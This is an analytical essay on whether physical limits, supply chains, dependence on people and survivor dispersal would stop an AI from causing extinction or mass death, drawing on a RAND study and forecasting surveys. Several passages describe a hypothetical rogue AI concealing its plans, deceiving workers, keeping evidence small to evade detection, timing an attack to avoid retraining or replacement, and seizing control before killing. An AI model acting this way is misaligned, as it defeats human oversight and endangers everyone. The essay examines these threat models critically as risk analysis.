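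The protein study also shows how easily an AI's designs can reach a laboratory. OpenAI ran the tests with the company Onava, and the work was legitimate and public. As such arrangements become routine, laboratories will have less reason to find an AI's designs unusual.

### Factories and supply chains

A working design still has to be manufactured. Lee compares a superintelligence that has thought of a new weapon with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw that nuclear fission could make a powerful bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Einstein to sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs.

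Lee also imagines a modern person sent back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even a firearms expert would starve or be killed long before making a gun, because a gun requires mines, furnaces and tools that require other tools. *Contra EY* makes the same point about pencils. A pencil's wood, graphite, lacquer, metal and rubber come from different parts of the world, and tens of millions of people help make and move them.

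An AI could try to take over existing factories instead of building its own. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter with manufacturing experience who says this is "not how factories work". An automated factory makes a particular set of products. People have to adjust the machinery before it can make anything else, and they also bring in materials, move unfinished goods between production lines and do the final assembly. Some processes are slow even when everything is ready, and a new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a specialised factory. The commenter thinks a superintelligence could shorten this, but only by redesigning and replacing machines, which also takes time.

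The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), raises the same objection to the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines robot factories building more robot factories until they cover the Nevada desert. She asks who would supply the materials. If robots mine and carry them, somebody has to build those robots first, which also takes materials. Rapidly expanding the output of one advanced product requires expanding the output of all its components, so a huge robot workforce requires changes across the whole world economy. She expects this to take "decades at best".

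Hossenfelder agrees with Aschenbrenner that machines will soon outsmart people, and she expects them to make discoveries simply by reading more of the scientific literature than any human can. She disagrees with him about speed. Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced AI models to need 100 gigawatts of power by 2030, but the largest AI data centre in September 2026 had slightly under one gigawatt.

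None of this is a hard limit. Physics allows mines, ports and robot factories, since people have built them, starting from nothing. That took centuries, but existing factories have converted to war production much faster. American car makers stopped building civilian cars in early 1942 and were soon making tanks and aircraft engines. They already had workers, tools and a government giving orders, all of which a rogue AI would lack at the start.

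### An AI's dependence on human industry

A rogue AI could also shut itself down by doing too much damage too soon, because it runs on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and constant repair. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. Robots could not replace these workers, because people repair the robots. Michael Vermeer of RAND likewise lists the ability to keep running without people as one of four capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction.

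This dependence on people would give an AI that valued its own future a strong reason not to attack early, but it gives no protection against an AI that is indifferent to its survival or misjudges how much it needs people. *Contra EY* considers an AI that wants only to kill everyone and doesn't mind dying with them. The essay replies that every plan such an AI could pursue either requires decades of experiments or is something people could already do without AI. The second half of this reply is a large concession, because any disaster people can already cause is physically possible, and the essay admits that an AI might make such a disaster somewhat more likely.

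Those who fear extinction also argue that an AI would need to keep little industry. In one scenario, everyone has died and one AI of human ability is left on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The panel could last 30 years. Abandoned buildings would contain millions of spare chips and panels, which the robots could salvage to run more copies of the AI. The robots could repair each other and build more robots, and the copies would have decades to relearn how to make chips.

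This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would stop working as soon as the power grid failed. But it assumes robots that can find, dismantle and repair almost anything without help, and no such robots exist yet. An AI that attacked before they existed would be risking its survival on being able to build them from scrap.

The AI could avoid the gamble by waiting until people had automated power stations, mines and chip factories for their own reasons. But waiting would also be risky, because its developers might retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover what it was planning, and a rival AI might act first. Its dependence on people would therefore give it a reason to wait, but a long wait might be too risky.

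### Ordinary means and hired hands

The nanomachine scenario attracts so much criticism partly because it needs technology that nobody has, but mass death does not require such technology. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the states with nuclear weapons hold about 12,000 warheads between them. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and the industry that supplies modern armies all exist within physical limits, so an AI would not need to exceed those limits to set off a kind of disaster that has already happened or that governments have spent decades preparing for. Whether such means could kill everyone is a separate and much harder question.

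An AI also doesn't need a body if it can get people to act for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Lee doubts that this would achieve much, because an AI has no friends or family and can't meet anyone in person. It might trick a few gullible people out of money, but a serious project would need helpers who worked for months or years and kept it secret from everyone they knew.

His own example of the atomic bomb suggests otherwise. Most of the people who worked on it did not know what they were making. They were paid to operate machines and watch dials, and were told that the work was important to the war. An AI running an apparently normal company could divide up a project in the same way, so that few or none of its many employees would need to know the project's purpose.

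The bomb project also shows the limits of this method. A government at war supported it with police, money and censorship, and Soviet spies still got into the central laboratory. An AI would struggle to hide a large project, though it could probably hide the project's purpose from most of the people working on it.

### Robots in 2026

An AI that could use robots would need fewer people. In 2023, Lee described robots as too few and too specialised to be much use to an AI trying to take over the world, and he expected this to change over decades.

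The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025. At 9 per cent a year the total doubles about every eight years, which fits Lee's timescale. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, or about 700 for each industrial robot, and most of these robots repeat a few movements in a fixed place.

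The number of humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, is growing much faster from a far lower base. Companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Shipments have quadrupled this year, according to Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Levi Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that companies can now build them at scale but must still show that they work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth it. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical machines and the humanoids that get the headlines.

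The two growth rates lead to very different futures. If manufacturers ship about 45,000 humanoids in 2026 and the number quadruples every year, they will ship some 46 million in 2031, around half the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year. Few products have grown that fast for that long, and Hossenfelder's point about components applies fully. Still, the calculation shows that a forecast of "decades" depends on humanoids not becoming useful soon, and the evidence from 2026 does not settle whether they will.

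Governments are trying to speed up the adoption of robots. China's latest five-year plan puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and its factories already have about 2 million robots. People are thus removing one of the main physical obstacles to an AI takeover for ordinary commercial reasons, regardless of any AI's goals.

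### Prevention, delay and detection

The table sorts these constraints by what they would prevent, what they would only delay and what people might notice.

| Constraint | What it prevents | What it only delays | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to copy a cell | Replicators far more efficient than life, if Cannell is right | Nothing | Nothing |
| Experiments | A complex new technology within days | The same technology over several years | Laboratory orders and staff |
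| Supply chains | A robot industry within weeks | A robot industry over years or decades | Construction and large purchases |
| Dependence on people | The survival of an AI that destroys industry too early | An attack by an AI that can wait | The spread of automation |

Only the first of these is a hard limit, and it rules out a kind of machine without ruling out any kind of disaster. The others prevent an outcome only if the scenario has a deadline.

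A delay can still prevent extinction if people use it to detect the threat and act. Secret projects leave traces, sometimes in unexpected places. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. But he was looking for his colleagues' work and knew what its absence meant. A laboratory that receives one order for an unfamiliar protein, or a supplier that sells a few more motors than usual, may see nothing worth reporting. Detection therefore depends on someone comparing many small pieces of evidence, and an AI that understood this would try to keep each piece small.

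Lee recommends keeping the computers that control power plants, pipelines and weapons off the internet, with human staff on site, and being careful about deploying autonomous machines widely. He expects any takeover to happen gradually over several decades, with plenty of time to change course. That assumes people would be willing to change course. A country that relied on robots for its food, electricity and defence would suffer badly if it switched them off, and its rivals might keep theirs running.

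## How hard it would be to kill every human being

Even if nobody stopped an attacker in time, the attacker would still have to reach more than eight billion people, some of them on remote islands, in deserts or north of the Arctic Circle. Every route to extinction requires this, so a sound argument that it is impossible would rule out all of them.

The most detailed test of that argument is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon.

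### What the RAND study tested

Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of society or any other catastrophe that left survivors. They also declined to estimate a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, and the team doubted that such figures are useful for making policy.

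They examined three threats commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each, they considered what an AI would have to do and whether anyone would survive.

One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but showing that three scenarios fail would not prove it, because a fourth might succeed. However, the word "conclusively" sets a high standard, and a sceptic could use it to reject any scenario with a doubtful step.

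### Nuclear weapons, disease and climate

The study came close to ruling out human extinction by nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

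Like the Los Alamos calculation about igniting the atmosphere, this finding depends on a quantity being too small to cause the catastrophe. However, governments choose how many warheads to build, so the number is not a hard limit. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that it is impossible "at present" for an AI to get the weapons launched, because the command systems have strict safeguards. The study adds that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

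Disease came closer to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A large forecasting tournament in 2022 used a similar threshold, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. To meet that definition, a disaster would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive.

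The main obstacle the study identifies is isolation. Communities that saw a species-ending pandemic coming would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to find a way to reach them. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa closed its harbours to infected ships and had no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. But American Samoa's governor had heard about the epidemic in time, and a community without warning could not protect itself this way. The authors could not decide whether disease was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

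If an AI only sped up ordinary climate change, people would move to places where they could still live, even to the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the study concluded, in its most surprising result, that enough of them would leave humanity nowhere to live. It called this "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it added that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

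No law of physics rules this out. The obstacles are making enough gas and hiding the production, and there is some evidence about how hard hiding it would be. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had been rising for about five years. By 2019 other scientists had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An extinction attempt would need vastly more gas, so monitors would probably notice it much sooner. But the warning would help only if governments could still act on it.

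The three results differ because dispersal helps a great deal against a danger that has to travel from place to place, such as a bomb or an infection, but much less against a change in something everyone shares, such as the temperature of the air.

### Four things an AI would need

The study lists four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- It has the objective of causing human extinction.
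- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can avoid detection.
- It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have seen AI scheme and deceive.

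The first item may be a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a human could supply the objective. ABC News notes that in the study's biological attack scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack with AI's help. The AI would not need harm as its own objective. Only a few people have ever wanted to kill the whole species, themselves included. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, hoped to bring about the end of the world.

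The fourth item is a harder obstacle because today's AI depends on people to keep it running. After a disaster that killed most people, it would still have to find the survivors, and today's AI would have no way to do that.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. He writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but on whether AI will one day kill everyone, he says, "It is not absurd to say it could." People who cite the study as proof that AI cannot cause extinction therefore overstate its findings. According to the study, a capable attacker might prefer to use several methods together, which would make extinction more likely than any one method alone.

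Vermeer nevertheless advises against halting AI development. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that in fact they value those benefits highly. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI posed no threat of extinction, because they also protect against other disasters.

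His argument against a shutdown is weaker. People who value AI's benefits highly can still think a pause is worthwhile, because it only delays those benefits. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely extinction is and how much a pause would reduce the risk, and the study was not designed to estimate either.

A more recent assessment was gloomier about nuclear war. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked 17 threats to human health in this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission judged two of them to have "extinction potential" despite their low probability. These were the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine.

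The two bodies disagree less than it seems. The commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, spoke of a "non-zero risk", which is compatible with RAND's view that some people would most likely survive. The commission had no model of extinction. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the commission's figures to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 89 people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 per cent for the next decade alone. These estimates combine the chance that an AI could kill everyone with the chance that it would try, so they do not measure how hard the killing would be.

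### Why only three methods?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, replied to the study within weeks. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes two main objections. One is that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. The Observatory doubts that the researchers could reliably predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

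The reply's logic is sound, but one reader objected that it "could have done with a concrete example". Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming a strategy RAND had missed. The same disagreement recurs throughout the debate. According to ABC News, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at the risks AI companies were taking, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called such arguments "sci-fi".

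If critics never have to name a method, no evidence could count against them, but sceptics can't reasonably demand a complete plan, which nobody could responsibly publish and a superintelligence might improve on anyway. RAND makes a sensible compromise by asking what any method would have to achieve. Isolated communities and an AI's need for people to maintain it would be obstacles even to many methods that nobody has thought of yet.

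The objection also matters less than the Observatory suggests, because the study's conclusion does not depend on all three methods failing. RAND could not rule out one of the methods and called another a true extinction threat. It already accepts that extinction is possible, and a fourth method would strengthen that case.

### Whether control would come before killing

The Observatory's second, more damaging objection is that an AI could take control before killing everyone. RAND asks whether an AI could kill everyone while people are still free to hide, quarantine themselves and fight back. But conquerors seldom begin by killing all their subjects. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, then take control. An AI that did the same could later cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

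The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam. On 14 May 1940 German aircraft destroyed the centre of the city, and the Netherlands surrendered the next day. By the Observatory's figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.00013

That is about 0.01 per cent, or one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. At the same rate, about a million people would die worldwide. An AI that could take over with that many deaths would never have to work out how to kill 99.99 per cent of humanity while the rest fled.

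The ratio leaves out most of what caused the surrender. The German army had invaded four days earlier and was already deep inside the country. Counting the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting roughly triples the ratio, though it remains tiny. Germany could destroy more cities and threatened to bomb Utrecht next. It also had troops to occupy the country and officials to run it. A rogue AI would have to acquire weapons, robots or human followers before it could make a comparable threat.

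The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. If people believed an AI meant to kill them all, they would have no reason to give in, so the AI would have to hide its intention or offer terms they believed. Nor does every country give in after one bombing. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the same war, roughly one in seven, and never surrendered. The Observatory says there are many other historical examples, but a fair sample would have to include the countries that fought on.

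The occupation that followed the surrender supports the Observatory better than the surrender itself does. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from Dutch police and officials who had kept careful registers of where everyone lived. Control of the country had made the killing far easier. Even so, thousands of people survived in hiding, and the occupation ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no such armies and could search for survivors indefinitely.

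One reader complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study extinction and not loss of control. That is a fair defence of the study's scope, but it doesn't answer the Observatory's objection. If control makes killing easier, a study that leaves control out will make extinction look harder than it is. The study does require the AI to control key physical systems, but that is much less than ruling the people who might resist.

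RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes a series of crisis exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which an AI has taken control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The participants most wanted fast tools for analysing AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that is harder to disable, and a detailed plan drawn up before the crisis. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, models the possibility that control could pass to AI without violence.

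The Observatory therefore describes an easier order of events than the one RAND tested, but does not show that an AI could complete the first step. It suggests that an AI might manipulate the news and social media until people no longer wanted to resist, or steal money and hire helpers, though it concedes that this is speculative. If an AI could gain lasting control of the whole world, people would get little protection from being numerous and widely spread. Without that control, it would still face most of the difficulty RAND describes.

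### People in remote places

An AI in control of the world might leave some people alone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on the reference site AISafety.info, reports this argument from participants in the 2022 tournament. Large numbers of people live in remote and harsh places, and many of them could survive a nuclear or biological attack. They would pose no threat to an AI unless they began to rebuild an advanced civilisation, so the AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down.

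A human parallel is India's treatment of the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. They attack visitors, and India could easily overpower them, but it forbids anyone to land there. However, India does this partly because its government thinks the islanders' lives matter, not only because they are harmless to India.

AISafety.info argues that an AI could wipe people out without targeting them. An industrial civilisation can keep growing until it runs short of energy and materials, whereas a bomb has a limited blast and an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect. An AI with unchallenged control might cover the land with factories and power stations, heat the planet, or block the sunlight. People in remote places would then die of the side effects, as many animals have. Fishing gear, ships and dams killed off the baiji, a dolphin of the Yangtze river, though nobody set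 out to exterminate it. A six-week survey of the river in 2006 found none.

The page lists several assumptions behind this reply. People might never build a superintelligence, might give it good values, might keep it under control or might stop it partway through its attempt. It might also care about humans just enough to spare them. The reply is therefore meant for someone who accepts that an AI might take over but thinks distance would save the species, and it gives no reason to think that a takeover will happen.

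Vermeer and colleagues at RAND found extinction implausible unless someone deliberately sought it, but they limited that finding to the three scenarios they studied. An AI whose industry made the Earth uninhabitable would not need the objective of causing extinction, which is one of the four capabilities on RAND's list.

### Waste heat and the Earth's energy balance

Heat is the side effect that physics describes best. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. If something adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too.

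Only new heat has this effect. Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that solar panels and wind turbines mostly redirect energy the Earth would have absorbed from the Sun anyway, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear power release stored energy. Sunlight that satellites collect in space and beam down would also add new heat, because it would otherwise have missed the Earth.

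*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) provides the figures for an estimate, in exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, reflects 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 3.8 million. Humanity uses 633 exajoules a year, about 1/6,000 of what the Earth absorbs.

The energy that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins, or 15 degrees Celsius. If the greenhouse effect keeps trapping the same share of the outgoing heat, the new heat H needed to hold the surface at a temperature T is:

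H = 3,800,000 × [(T/288)⁴ − 1] exajoules a year

People do not need boiling temperatures to die of heat. In humid air at about 35 degrees, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that a global warming of 11 or 12 degrees would at times bring such conditions to the places where most people now live. For a warming of 12 degrees, T is 300 kelvins:

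H = 3,800,000 × [(300/288)⁴ − 1] ≈ 680,000 exajoules a year

This is about 1,100 times the energy humanity uses today. The table gives the same calculation for other temperatures. The last column shows how long it would take to reach each one if world energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, all of it from sources that add new heat.

| Warming | New heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 15 per cent growth |
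|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.4 per cent | 85 | 30 |
| 12 degrees | 18 per cent | 1,100 | 47 |
| 40 degrees | 68 per cent | 4,100 | 56 |
| 85 degrees (water boils) | 181 per cent | 11,000 | 62 |

At 40 degrees of warming, the average surface temperature would be 55 degrees Celsius, close to the highest air temperature ever measured. Any survivors would have to take refuge somewhere like the interior of Antarctica and grow food where nobody has ever farmed.

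Nachtrieb and Smith place their own limit at the boiling point of water and calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year would reach it in 67 years. Their figure implies a starting temperature of about −18 degrees, which the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the Earth's actual average temperature shortens the time to 62 years. The boiling point would not stop machines that could stand the heat, since a hotter planet can radiate more energy, although Nachtrieb and Smith call it a "hard physical limit".

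The dates are very uncertain. The 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, and AI used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's consumption grew at that rate from that small base, each of the later dates would be about 40 years further off. Nachtrieb and Smith expect high energy prices and more efficient chips to slow the growth. The energy use of an AI with robot factories might grow much faster. If energy use doubled every year, the Earth would be 12 degrees warmer in about ten years, and the surface would reach boiling point between three and four years after that. Warmer air would also hold more water vapour, which traps heat, so less heat from energy use might be enough to reach these temperatures.

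A different growth rate changes the dates but not their order. People would lose most of the land they live on long before heat limited the growth of machines. The laws of physics limit industry on Earth, but only at a level far above what humans could survive, so the limit would not protect them.

For waste heat to matter on this scale, the AI would need an enormous new source of energy. At 680,000 exajoules a year, all the coal, oil and gas that Nachtrieb and Smith count would last less than a year. Only nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space could sustain that rate. Physics allows both, but nobody yet produces commercial power from either.

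An AI that ran on ordinary solar power would add little new heat, but it could still warm the planet by covering pale ground with dark panels. In the extreme case, the Earth would absorb the 30 per cent of sunlight that it now reflects, and the same formula gives a warming of about 27 degrees. Farmland would run out long before the planet warmed that much. Panels that turn 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity yield about 37 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 100 times the energy humanity uses today would take about 54 million square kilometres of panels, more than all the world's crops and pasture occupy. An AI could put many of them in deserts or at sea if it had a reason to spare farmland.

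Even a slight concern for humans might be enough for an AI to spare some of them. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that could build in space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet its sunlight. But an AI would probably build up its industry on Earth before it could move into space, and at that stage it would give up much more by sparing the planet.

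## Catastrophes short of extinction

A proof that physical limits prevent any AI from ever killing the last few thousand people would rule out extinction. The fourth step of the argument would then be that AI cannot cause mass death, but this needs a separate proof, because a disaster can kill a great many people without killing everyone.

### From extinction to mass death

Let E be the event that AI kills everyone, and C the event that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Whenever E happens, C happens too, so E is a subset of C. The rest of C consists of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity and leave survivors. The two parts don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

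P(C) = P(E) + P(C and not E)

P(C) is at least as large as P(E), because the probability of a lesser catastrophe cannot be negative. An estimate of P(E) therefore gives a lower bound on P(C), but no upper bound below 1. For example, a proof that extinction is impossible sets P(E) to zero but does not change the probability of a lesser catastrophe, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Say that extinction is impossible, but AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing exactly a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is:

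0.02 × 0.1 × 8,200,000,000 = 16,400,000

If there is a 2 per cent chance that 820 million people die and a 98 per cent chance that nobody does, the expected death toll is about 16 million, roughly that of the First World War. A 0.2 per cent chance of extinction has the same expected toll among people now alive. Anyone who would take that risk of extinction seriously for their sake has as much reason to take the risk of this lesser catastrophe seriously.

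RAND judged that some people would most likely survive even if every nuclear warhead exploded. By the reasoning in step 4, this would mean that nuclear war cannot cause mass death, which few people would accept.

A defender of step 4 could reply that whatever makes extinction impossible may also make mass death impossible. This is sometimes true. If no AI could ever build self-replicating nanomachines, for example, no AI could kill anyone with them. But the best reasons for doubting extinction concern the last survivors. Isolated communities can shut themselves off, and an AI would have to keep running without human help while it searched for them. Neither obstacle protects the billions of people in towns and cities. Under RAND's test, even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would not count as causing extinction.

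The limits on experiments, factories and prediction do constrain AI's ability to cause mass death, but they mostly apply to new weapons and intricate plans, not to pandemics and nuclear weapons. A defender of step 4 would have to show that AI could never help cause a disaster that people can already cause without it.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters routinely give separate figures for the two outcomes. The 2022 tournament behind the *Lancet* commission's figures, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 people: specialists in various risks, and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Its organiser was the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people can predict such things. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the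 AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

We can use these figures to ask how much risk would remain if the argument from physical limits ruled out extinction completely. The formula for the probability of C, given that E doesn't happen, is:

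P(C | not E) = (P(C) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

For 2100, this gives (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 0.97, or about 9.3 per cent, for the experts and about 1.8 per cent for the superforecasters. These results are rough, because they treat two medians as if one person held both views. Still, ruling out extinction entirely would remove only about a quarter of the experts' risk of catastrophe and less than a fifth of the superforecasters'.

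A danger's likelihood of causing extinction can be a poor guide to its likelihood of causing a catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13), but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074 per cent against 0.38).

The tournament also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their estimate for catastrophe, 1.82 per cent, was close to that of all superforecasters. This group had only 16 members, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting the distant future. But the result is weak evidence that people can become much more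 sceptical about extinction without becoming much more sceptical about mass death.

These numbers are all estimates rather than measurements. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, as a reader points out in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such risks. The experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

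No one can yet say whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 of the short-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The institute has since put similar questions to a newer panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, which asked about catastrophe but reports no figure for extinction. The forecasters considered two futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within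 five years:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2 per cent in the earlier example is what the median expert expects by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the expected death toll would be at least 82 million. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

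People who disagree sharply about extinction can come closer to agreeing about broader harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study that spent weeks bringing together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, the worried group's was 20 per cent, and neither side moved much towards the other. But when the question covered the next thousand years and included major declines in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group said 40 per cent. Part of this agreement must come from the much longer period. The rest suggests that many sceptics doubt a particular outcome and date but would not accept that AI is safe.

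### How low the bar for "catastrophic" can go

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a threshold for catastrophe far below the death of a tenth of humanity. It requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The crash of one full airliner would pass the threshold of 50 people, and extinction would kill about 164 million times that many.

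The law counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Information that a person could easily have found elsewhere does not count.

New York first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, then lowered it to "more than 50" to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models.

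These laws show that the states thought disasters much smaller than extinction were worth preventing, though a legal definition is not evidence that AI will ever kill 50 people. The laws also require fairly little of developers. In California, large developers must publish their safety plans, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They don't need the state's permission to release a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Someone can find these duties reasonable without believing that AI could cause extinction, or even a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

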